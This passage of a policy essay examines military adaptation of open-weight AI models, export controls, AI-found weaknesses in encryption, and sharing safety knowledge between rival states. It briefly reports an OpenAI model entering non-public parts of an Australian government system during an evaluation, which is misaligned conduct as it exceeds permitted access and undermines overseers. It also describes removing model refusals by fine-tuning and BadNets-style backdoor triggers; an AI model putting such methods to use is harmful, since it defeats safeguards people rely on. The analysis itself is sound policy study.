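Opponents of release first point out that nobody can recall a published model. Whoever holds the weights can also train away its refusals, and Gomes cites a finding by the UK institute that this takes a few dozen examples and a few minutes. Gomes replies that closed models share the weakness, since Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from a hosted OpenAI model in 2024 with ten examples, for less than $0.20. This only partly answers the objection, because OpenAI could delete the altered model, which a developer can't do once the weights are published.

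Publication also reaches every recipient at once. A laboratory that sends the damage model to one university can spend a few days checking who employs the team, but if it posts the model online, it has nobody to check and end-use controls can do very little. Defenders of openness answer that everyone gets the same benefit. That is often a good answer for software security, because the people repairing a program can use the same tool as the people attacking it, but it works less well for target detection. An army that already has a good detector gains nothing from a free one, while its poorly equipped neighbour may gain a lot, and having the same detector doesn't protect either army's guns.

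The premise that recent AI has changed most is that general models can be adapted for intelligence and targeting. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that policymakers had concentrated on whether models might help someone build biological or chemical weapons, and had neglected their existing military use for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Developers train general models on personal data from the web, so a model that an army adapts may help it profile and track civilians. These models also make frequent mistakes, which in targeting can kill the wrong person.

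A bad model can be more dangerous to civilians than a good one, which complicates any test based on military gain. *Mind the Gap* applies to closed models as much as open ones. It proposes keeping commercial models out of military systems and personal data out of commercial models. Those measures would regulate training data and armies' own conduct, and they only indirectly support restricting publication.

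### Whether general models are the right target

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that large language models are the wrong target for weapon controls. They begin with two military uses of small systems that no threshold on training compute would catch. Ukraine is deploying models with millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on processors roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as the Nvidia H200 chips used in data centres. Someone in China built a dataset called Zhousidun to train detectors that find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers.

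Their second argument is political. Officials never defined the "weaponization" they wanted to prevent, so they treated compute, which they could measure, as the danger itself. When industry complained about the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department discussed burdens on companies and relations with allies, but it had no stated military risk to weigh the repeal against.

Gupta and Reddie would base controls on what a system can do and how someone intends to use it. They count an AI system as weaponized if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain a lopsided advantage in conflict, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so, whatever its developer intended. A system that materially helps produce these effects also counts. They propose measuring capability with tests that specify the data, scoring, operating conditions and hardware. A military test might measure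 how many targets a detector finds when its sensor is degraded. Government evaluators would run the tests on secure computers, and officials would adjust export thresholds based on the results.

To protect ordinary research, the definition excludes systems that would need substantial retraining to become dangerous, such as a crop-monitoring model. It includes systems that need only "low-resource modifications". This boundary is sensible, but "substantial" is left undefined. Köksal and Alatan turned a small public model into a missile-site detector with 301 pictures. If that is a low-resource modification, the definition could cover nearly every capable vision model on the internet, including the damage model. If it isn't, the definition misses one of the clearest military adaptations in the open literature. A usable rule would need a numerical threshold, such as how many labelled images and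 hours of computing an average engineer would need to reach a given score.

Gupta and Reddie accept that compute still matters, and that developers could tune their models to pass the tests. Testing would also have to come before publication, because officials could not respond to a bad result by withholding a model that was already public.

### What armed forces have done with open models

In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science. They had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to create ChatBIT, which was meant to help with intelligence and operational decisions. According to the paper, ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but the researchers didn't explain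 how they measured this or say whether any unit used it. In a separate paper, two researchers at the Chinese state aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming from aircraft.

The papers are good evidence that a licence won't stop a foreign army's researchers. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and lawyers doubt that such terms are enforceable, partly because weights may not qualify for copyright. But the papers offer little evidence of military gain, because nobody published a trial showing that officers worked faster or more accurately with ChatBIT than without it. Chinese companies had also released open models of similar size by then, so the researchers could probably have built much the same thing without Meta's.

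Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and it later extended this to several allies. The contractor Scale AI offered a version called Defense Llama for planning operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses. In an advertisement, it recommended guided bombs against a concrete building. The Intercept showed the advertisement to weapons experts, one of whom called the answer worthless. One advertisement is a small sample, and the version soldiers use may be better, but the case shows that a contractor can sell a military product without first demonstrating that it gives good military advice.

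In October 2025 Reuters reported finding references to DeepSeek's models in a dozen tenders that Chinese military bodies had issued that year, and to Alibaba's Qwen in only one. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they thought would take human planners 48 hours.

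A tender is better evidence of demand than a research paper, because a military office is preparing to spend money. It still doesn't show that anyone delivered the product or that it worked. The Xi'an figure measures speed but not how many of the assessments were right, which a commander also needs to know. The tenders also don't show how much the Chinese army gained from the weights being open, since DeepSeek is a Chinese company and the army could presumably have obtained its models anyway. A foreign army with no such company at home could gain more from open weights, but there is little public evidence about those armies.

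The records strongly suggest that armed forces want open models and can adapt them, but they don't support confident claims about how much better those forces now fight. The most striking evidence of a gain, the 20 soldiers who matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000, comes from Maven, which is not an open model.

### Marginal risk

Much of this uncertainty is about marginal risk, because nobody outside these armies knows what they could have done without open models. Marginal risk was central to a July 2024 report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. NTIA compared the risks and benefits of open models with those of closed models and other existing technology, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence,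 evaluate it against set thresholds, and restrict particular models if the evidence justified doing so.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had turned the same idea into steps in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst identifies a threat, assesses how serious it is without the open model, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model makes the threat worse, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions.

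The threat from the damage model is that an army could adapt it to find artillery. Detectors, the xBD pictures and the competition winners' code are already public, so the army can start without the laboratory. Its enemies can use decoys and camouflage or move their guns. To measure how much the laboratory's weights would help, a defence ministry could train two howitzer detectors on the same few hundred labelled pictures, one starting from those weights and the other from the best public model. If the first scored 31 on average precision and the second 30, publication would add almost nothing. If the scores were 50 and 30, the laboratory would have a good reason to withhold the weights. The experiment would cost little, but someone with access to military images would have to run it, and a foreign government might not believe the result.

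Comparing each new model with the best free one misses gains that accumulate over several releases. Suppose five developers, one after another, each release a detector three points better than the best free alternative. If officials object only to gains of five points or more, they will approve every release, and an army will be able to download a detector fifteen points better than any that was free at the start. Comparing each model with what was free on a fixed date would reveal the total gain, but it would also penalise the fifth developer for the first four releases, and withholding the fifth model would remove only three of the fifteen points.

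The marginal benefit of publishing matters too, and it is small if the university can get nearly all the value from a hosted account. The laboratory can also decide separately what to release, since each component of an AI system has its own degree of openness (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026). It could publish the test method and the scores on local housing while keeping the weights on a server. Rescuers without an internet connection couldn't use the server, but they might get a copy on a locked device.

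NTIA's programme of public monitoring did not last. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open models. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the London defence think tank RUSI, an executive order of June 2026 then provided for a voluntary government preview of "covered models", those above a classified threshold. Hess (2026) writes in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models are reportedly exempt and that the White House has no plans to publish the review framework.

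The review is described as voluntary, but it seems to have more force in practice. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. So the government moved from a public method that never restricted anything to a hidden one that apparently does. Officials in another country couldn't apply the hidden method because they don't know its threshold.

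Exempting open models from the reviews is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can reverse their release. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the reviews should cover them and that the government should ban models that fail. It also quotes the usual objection, from the reporter Tony Peng, that published weights spread worldwide in minutes and a US ban would mainly stop law-abiding Americans. This objection is convincing for a model already online, but much less so for a review before release, when only the developer has the weights.

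### Where export control can still act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, is more pessimistic because controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, asks in *Model Panic* whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only affects who can get it easily.

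The rules now in force suggest that advanced chips might be a chokepoint, because large models need them for training and for serving many users, and chips are physical goods. The November 2026 rule on remote computing relies on this. The Bureau of Industry and Security also began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it considers likely places for diversion, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in the United States. These controls could slow an army that wants to run a large open model for thousands of analysts. They would not stop anyone from running a howitzer detector on a laptop, and they make advanced chips harder to get for Brazilian and Indonesian universities, which are among the users that Gomes worries about.

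Gomes would build the control into the chips, so that they could attest to what they were running and limit large unapproved jobs. The weights could then circulate freely. However, a great many existing chips lack this feature, and small military models will run on them for years.

Governments can also restrict the technical help that people provide. An army that downloads a model may still need engineers to choose the training images, connect the model to a drone feed and work out why it fails in fog. American rules on support for military end uses can cover that work even when the model is public. The rules apply only to people under American jurisdiction, but experienced engineers are much scarcer than copies of a model.

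Controls on model outputs look less promising for open weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes outputs as a largely unaddressed problem in export law. A company that hosts a model and gives a foreign user controlled weapons data is an identifiable exporter, but when the user runs a downloaded model at home, no company sees the question or sends the answer.

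### Whether weights are speech

The remaining option is to stop publication. In the United States, a developer would probably challenge that under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing schemes that block publication in advance.

The nearest precedent is encryption software, which the US government required a licence to export in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, holding that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals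 court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules violated the amendment.

Lawyers disagree about whether this reasoning extends to weights. An essay in Lawfare argues that it doesn't, because people use source code to explain ideas but use weights only as instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are models of human expression and that restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American speech law. Under that test, the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary.

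The second essay makes an exception for models built for one technical purpose, such as folding proteins, on the assumption that they get only the protection that scientific data normally get. The damage model would fall into that group, so its developer would have a weaker claim to protection than the developer of a chatbot. A research paper explaining how to build the damage model would have a much stronger claim than either model's weights.

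Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court described the standard protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period, go to court to enforce a refusal, and prove that the film is unprotected. The court must rule quickly. Later cases added that officials need definite criteria.

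Building in these safeguards would be prudent, because the system could then survive even if a court later decided that weights are speech. Deadlines and definite criteria would also help a foreign laboratory predict the decision, which the June letter to Anthropic did not do. The drawback is that officials might have to reveal in court why a model is dangerous, and might run out of time on a hard case. The First Amendment also binds only American authorities, so the United States might be unable to promise a control on publication that other governments could adopt quickly.

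### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

In December 2026 the argument over openness moved from model weights to a set of mathematical findings. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects banking and private messages. Much of this encryption depends on problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. A computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers, for example, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible.

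The two companies did not name the affected systems. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. VandeHei reports that Google had made similar, though less extensive, progress. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

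VandeHei reports that the companies told the government and that the administration asked them to pause this line of work, but could not establish whether all of them paused. The New York Times had reported a similar request from the NSA. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. The NSA has since disputed reports that it tried to slow the research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The joint statement announced no pause. The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened the security of their strongest models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

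Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) for careful disclosure without slowing the research. She writes that attempts to break a system are what make it trustworthy, and that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, which directly supports her second point. A pause in American laboratories would therefore delay these discoveries only until someone else made them.

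The value of that time depends on how quickly people can replace the old encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and small banks will probably take longer. A pause of a few months would cover only part of that period, though it could give the most critical systems time to change over.

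Goldwasser's critics have a better argument for pausing codebreaking research than they usually get credit for. Defenders already know they need to move to the post-quantum standards, so further work on breaking the old methods adds little to defence and creates more for a spy to steal. But someone also has to attack the new standards before the whole internet depends on them, and that takes the same researchers and models. A pause limited to the old methods would lose much less than a pause on all codebreaking research.

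Withholding the findings is easier to defend than stopping the work. Published ideas are normally among the least enabling things a laboratory can share, but a state with large computers might gain more from a paper describing the attack than from any set of weights. The marginal risk of publishing is high now and will fall as people replace the old encryption, but it won't fall to zero, because intelligence agencies may have stored intercepted messages they can't read yet.

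When the companies announced that AI models had helped find the weaknesses, they also told rival laboratories that a similar search is likely to succeed. They probably had to, because few organisations would rush an expensive replacement without being told why. They have not said when, or whether, they will publish the methods, but they could do so at much lower risk once most systems have moved to the new standards. The laboratory with the damage model has no similar date to wait for, because an army can't change how its howitzers look from above.

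## Sharing safety knowledge with a rival

Publishing a finding gives it to everyone, so a government may prefer to share safety knowledge privately with one rival whose accidents could also harm its own people. For example, a faulty detector could lead a foreign army to shell a neighbour's territory by mistake. The A Coruña text encourages exchanges on safety without distinguishing between friends and rivals. The best-documented exchanges with rivals concern nuclear weapons.

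### American help with nuclear locks

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied why a government that would benefit from safer weapons abroad sometimes shares safety technology and sometimes withholds it. He compared four cases involving American technology for preventing nuclear accidents, theft or unauthorised use. The United States shared basic locks with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, and complex devices with Russia between 1994 and 2007. It withheld complex devices from China between 1990 and 1999 and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003.

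Permissive action links, or PALs, are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly so that a rogue officer or an ally's soldiers could not fire one. The early versions put a coded switch in the circuit that arms the weapon and kept the code away from the crew, an idea simple enough to explain without describing the bomb. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described it in a speech in December 1962 and encouraged the Soviet Union to take similar precautions. Soviet engineers could then design their own locks from that description.

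Later PALs are much harder to share. Designers build them deep inside the warhead so that a thief can't bypass them, and some disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. To fit one to a foreign warhead, an engineer would need to know that warhead's layout and would probably reveal a good deal about American warheads. The recipient would also need more than drawings, because the people who built the device have tacit knowledge, such as which parts fail in a fire, that they can pass on only by working with the recipient's engineers for some time. Ding argues that complex help therefore depends on trust between the two countries' scientists, while basic help does not.

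The recipient also needs to trust the provider. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared American locks might contain a hidden "kill switch". Some American officials feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, a concern that had also kept the Clinton administration from sharing them with China. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on aid to Pakistan such as fences, helicopters, night-vision equipment and training, none of which required anyone to open a warhead. Pakistan later said it had built code locks itself.

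Russian scientists had worked with their American counterparts for longer. In 1988, during the Joint Verification Experiment, each side's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The heads of the two countries' weapons laboratories began visiting each other in 1992, and two years later the governments signed an agreement to exchange warhead safety and security technology. American and Chinese laboratories also began exchanges in 1994, but these ended in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

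Ding weighs this account against two others. The first is that governments share when sharing is cheap. This fits the Soviet case, but the programmes in Russia cost far more than a few locks for Pakistan would have. The second is that governments refuse when help might encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. This is plausible for Pakistan, which had tested its bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but less so for China, which the treaty recognises as a nuclear-armed state.

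Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially when the same country is the provider in all of them. Besides its scientists' friendships, Russia in the 1990s differed from China because it was poor, it wanted help, and Washington badly feared the theft of its nuclear material. That fear doesn't fully explain the transfer, since Washington also worried about theft in Pakistan and still withheld the locks. But with so few cases, trust could be a sign of good political relations rather than a separate cause of the transfer. Ding's study is good evidence that the complexity of a safety device can affect whether rivals share it, but much weaker evidence that building trust between scientists would be enough to make a government share the next one.

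The cases are also about whether the United States shared safety knowledge, not whether the recipient gained capability. A lock adds nothing to a bomb's range or explosive power, so it adds almost no capability directly. It could add some indirectly, because a government that trusts its locks may be willing to move weapons closer to a border or keep more of them ready to fire.

Software is easier to copy than a warhead component, so an army could receive a complex AI safety technique as code and use at least part of it without months of joint work. That removes some of the protection that tacit knowledge gave the Americans. But the fear of a kill switch is even more reasonable with a neural network. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a road-sign detector that worked normally, except that it usually identified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign.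 An army that accepted a rival's detector could not easily rule out a similar trigger painted on the rival's howitzers. Accepting a description of the technique and training its own model would be safer. The provider would usually prefer that too, because a description reveals less.

### Four risks in four kinds of work

The PAL cases offer no guidance on which kinds of AI research are closer to the simple lock than to the complex one. Bucknall and colleagues try to sort them by asking what could go wrong when rivals work together on AI safety. They identify four risks:

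- The work could advance the frontier, making the most capable AI systems in the world more capable still.
- It could help the rival more than oneself, which matters most to the country in the lead.
- It could expose other secrets. To study how AI might attack a power grid, for example, researchers may need to describe the grid's weak points.
- It could enable sabotage, such as planting a hidden flaw in a tool that both sides will use.

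They then rate four areas of work. Verification means confirming someone's claim about a system. This is broader than its meaning in TEVV, where an engineer checks a system against its specification. Protocols are written procedures and shared standards. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software, and evaluations measure what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing secrets | Enabling sabotage |
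|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is fairly safe because the parties can agree beforehand on what to confirm, and confirming a known fact doesn't teach anyone how to build anything. Suppose an army says that the detector on its drones is the same one that passed a test in May. At the time of the test, a program computes a hash, a short string of characters, from the file of weights. Changing a single weight would change the hash, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the weights. An inspector who computes the hash again in July and gets the same string knows that the file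 hasn't changed. The inspector still has to make sure that the drone is running that file, and looking inside the drone could reveal other things, so some methods carry a moderate risk of exposing secrets. To guard against sabotage, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are the safest kind of safety knowledge to share because writing one mostly means organizing what every party already knows. States can also write a protocol around results, so that a standard for protecting model weights could require that an outsider fail to extract them in a test while each country keeps its own defences secret. But if the parties learn little from one another, the benefit comes mainly from following the same procedure. A common procedure helps a lot with reporting accidents, but it does much less for an army that doesn't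 know how to make its detector safe.

The "minimal" rating for sabotage through protocols seems too low. In the 2000s, the US National Security Agency promoted a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which became part of American and international standards. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose certain constants in it could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. The US standards agency withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this. A rival could hide a flaw in a military AI standard in the same way if the standard specified a particular algorithm or dataset, though a plain checklist would offer fewer places to hide one.

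Shared infrastructure is riskier because it serves many purposes. An army could train a howitzer detector at the same shared computing centre that researchers use to study model failures. The other partners would at least have some chance of noticing this, since they would be sharing the machines.

Bucknall and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgment and did not measure how much any rival gained from a project. They also rated each area as a whole, and gave verification low scores on the assumption that the partners would avoid the dangerous projects within it. An official could use the table to decide which requests to examine first, but would still have to examine each one.

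### Safety methods that also make models better

Sharing evaluations calls for caution mainly because testing a model properly means getting its best performance out of it, and the techniques for doing that work just as well outside the test. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions, and one model's accuracy on a standard set rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Leaving the sentence out would have led a tester to badly underestimate the model, but sharing the test would have shown a rival how to improve its own model just by adding that sentence.

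Training methods can have the same double effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, is a standard way to make models less harmful, but it also makes them more useful. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model trained without the method that had more than a hundred times as many weights. A laboratory that had shared the method purely as a safety measure would also have transferred one of the most valuable capability improvements of its time.

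Bucknall and colleagues call these gains "capability externalities". Safety research can produce them without being a pretext for capability research, so an official can't approve a request just because the applicant calls it safety work. The official also has to ask what else the recipient could do with the result.

### A test method and a report form

Suppose a rival army asks for help testing its target detector. Much of what it needs is ordinary statistics. If the detector raises false alarms on a fraction *p* of civilian images, the probability that it raises none on *n* independent civilian images is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the detector raised no false alarms on fifty civilian images, the army could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 6%, which would still allow some 600 false alarms in a search of 10,000 civilian images. To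 show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the army would need about 3,000 civilian images without a false alarm.

This rule is as safe as anything a government could share, because it is already in textbooks, reveals no secrets, and has no room for a hidden flaw. Sharing it could also stop an army from fielding a detector on the evidence of only fifty pictures.

Other parts of a TEVV method carry more risk. A general list of conditions to test, such as fog, snow, smoke and camouflage netting, is harmless, but a list based on where the provider's own detector failed would show the rival when its guns could move with less chance of being detected. The test images could reveal the resolution of the provider's sensors. A complete testing kit, with images and a scoring program, would let the rival compare candidate detectors and pick the best, so it would get a better weapon without learning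 to build one. The provider can avoid most of these risks by sharing the method and leaving the rival to collect its own images. A rival without many labelled images would struggle to run the test, but it would also struggle to train a detector.

An incident-reporting format is safer still, because it is a protocol. Each report might state when the incident happened, what type of system was involved, what it did, whether a person had approved the action, and whether the danger was over. Two armies could agree on this format without either learning anything about the other's technology. Bucknall and colleagues add that the parties must agree on what counts as an "AI incident", how serious one must be to require a report, and who should receive the report.

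The completed forms are more sensitive than the blank one. An army that reports its detector mistook snow-covered tractors for guns tells a rival what the detector can't handle in winter. It could instead report the consequences and leave out the technical cause, for example "an automated system fired across the border at 04:10; no officer ordered an attack; we have switched it off". That is enough to prevent a mistaken retaliation, but not to help another army avoid the same fault, which is the other reason for sharing reports. For that purpose, the two armies could exchange causes after fixing the faults, or share only the causes of faults in commercial software they both use.

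### A more reliable targeting model

The rival army might instead ask for a technique that makes its targeting model more reliable. If the model flags 800 howitzers and 200 civilian vehicles as targets, and the gunners fire once at each, the army fires 1,000 shells. If a new training technique lets the model correctly identify 150 of the civilian vehicles, the army fires 850 shells and still hits 800 howitzers. The technique spares 150 civilian vehicles, but it also saves 15% of the army's shells and the time needed to fire them. Nobody can share the first effect without the second, because both happen when the model gets better at telling civilian vehicles from howitzers.

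The laws of war make the problem worse, in a sense, because they require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A provider that withholds the technique for military reasons is refusing to help a rival comply more fully with the law. But if it shares the technique, the improved model may help the rival find the provider's own gunners.

Some safety techniques are much more like the PAL. A program could stop a weapon from engaging anything within 500 metres of a listed hospital until a second officer confirmed the target. A loitering drone could deactivate itself when it lost contact with its operator. These measures restrain the weapon without making it better at finding targets, so a government could describe them to a rival at little risk. They may still help the rival indirectly, as locks do, because a commander might launch more drones if stray ones switched themselves off.

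Techniques that help an operator judge when to doubt the model fall between the two. If a detector's confidence scores are accurate, a careful army can hold fire on anything below 95%, but a less careful one could use the same scores to decide which targets to hit first. The effect depends mostly on the recipient's orders, which the provider will rarely see.

An official could sort these requests by asking whether the technique would help the army hit more targets per hour or per shell. Adding a hospital rule would not, but the training technique in the example would. For confidence scores, the answer is a matter of degree, and the official would need to test them on the recipient's kind of system to estimate it. A rival is unlikely to lend its system for that test.

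### Whether reliability makes war less likely

A government might accept some capability transfer if a rival's more reliable weapons also made war less likely. The case for this is clearest with warning systems. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the false alarm. A more reliable Soviet system would have made Americans safer. The same holds for any AI system that could start a fight by mistake, such as one that guards a border or identifies approaching aircraft. Sensors that officers trust also make it easier to wait, because an officer who knows that the sensors fail in bad weather may feel pressure to act before the weather turns.

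The opposing argument is that people use a tool more when they trust it. A general may keep an erratic targeting model in storage, or have staff check every alarm, which gives them time to notice that something is wrong. If the model becomes reliable, the general has good reason to remove the checks and strike more targets. The number of mistakes could then rise even as the error rate falls. In the example above, the improved model makes 50 mistakes in 850 shots. If the army responded by firing five times as often, it would make 250 mistakes, more than the 200 it made with the worse model.

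Reliability in finding targets can also make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. Several countries put nuclear missiles on trucks so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a first strike. A model that reliably found those trucks would threaten these countries' ability to retaliate, and in a crisis they might fire early for fear of losing the missiles.

No historical case cleanly tests which effect is larger, because an army that buys more reliable weapons usually changes much else at the same time. The answer probably depends on who is harmed when the system works as its owner intends. Both sides benefit when a rival's warning system correctly shows that nobody is attacking, but a working target finder helps the rival locate the provider's guns. This is a good reason to share reliability methods for warning and for preventing accidental fire, and to be much more reluctant to share them for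 targeting. The distinction will be hard to maintain, because a method that helps a network ignore cloud glare over a missile field may also help one find howitzers through haze.

An article in War on the Rocks, an online national-security journal, suggests a way to improve safety without sharing methods. It argues that promises to keep a human in the loop are not enough for nuclear command, because AI can cause escalation by speeding up decisions or by feeding errors into the systems people rely on. It proposes that states agree on a maximum probability of an accidental nuclear launch, much as regulators limit the risk of an accident at a nuclear power station. Each state would work out for itself how to stay below the limit.

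Agreeing on such a limit would transfer almost no capability, but a country's safety record is too short to show whether it complies. By the rule of three, about 65 years of nuclear missiles without an accidental launch show only that a country's annual risk was probably below 5%, and any acceptable limit would be far lower. Engineers would have to estimate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. A rival would want to see those estimates, which are among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets.

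### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese scientists already work together on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues show that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI-safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments have done much less. AI was first on the agenda of a summit between their presidents in 2023, and officials held a meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024.

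In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say the agreement also excluded AI from nuclear command and control. The White House's summary of the meeting was narrower, and added only that the two countries should develop military AI prudently. The difference matters because AI could analyse satellite warnings or recommend targets while a president still made the final decision. The agreement involved no exchange of technical knowledge, so it carried none of the four risks, but it also gave neither side a way to make its systems safer.

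Two years later, on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters in New York that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He had just met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Chinese state media said only that the two had discussed issues relating to AI, according to the Associated Press report *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the proposal. That was probably wise, because China could otherwise have demanded more chips in return for agreeing to warnings. Experts quoted in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that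 China had stolen AI technology.

Within a week the US and Chinese governments had agreed in principle, and after Xi's visit to Washington both announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese statement as short on detail. The two governments' statements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

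Bessent described some of the American agenda on 10 November, including ways to assess advanced models before release and to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary mentioned neither. Assessing models is an evaluation topic, so it is the part of the agenda most likely to transfer capability. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

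On 20 November, after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) includes a longer quotation, which adds that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first statement covers every decision, including a drone firing at a single howitzer, which the second might allow without human involvement. A week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

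As of early December, neither government appears to have confirmed that the November dialogue took place or that the alert channel is working. They also have not said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or how the side that receives a warning should respond. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

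In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. The agreement did not require either country to explain how its weapons worked.

A similar rule for AI would have to cover more unusual incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the system had belonged to the Chinese army, Chinese officials might well have taken the intrusion for an American attack. A useful warning would give the affected system and the time, and state that nobody had ordered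 the intrusion and that it had stopped. It could omit how the model got in, which is the information that would transfer a capability.

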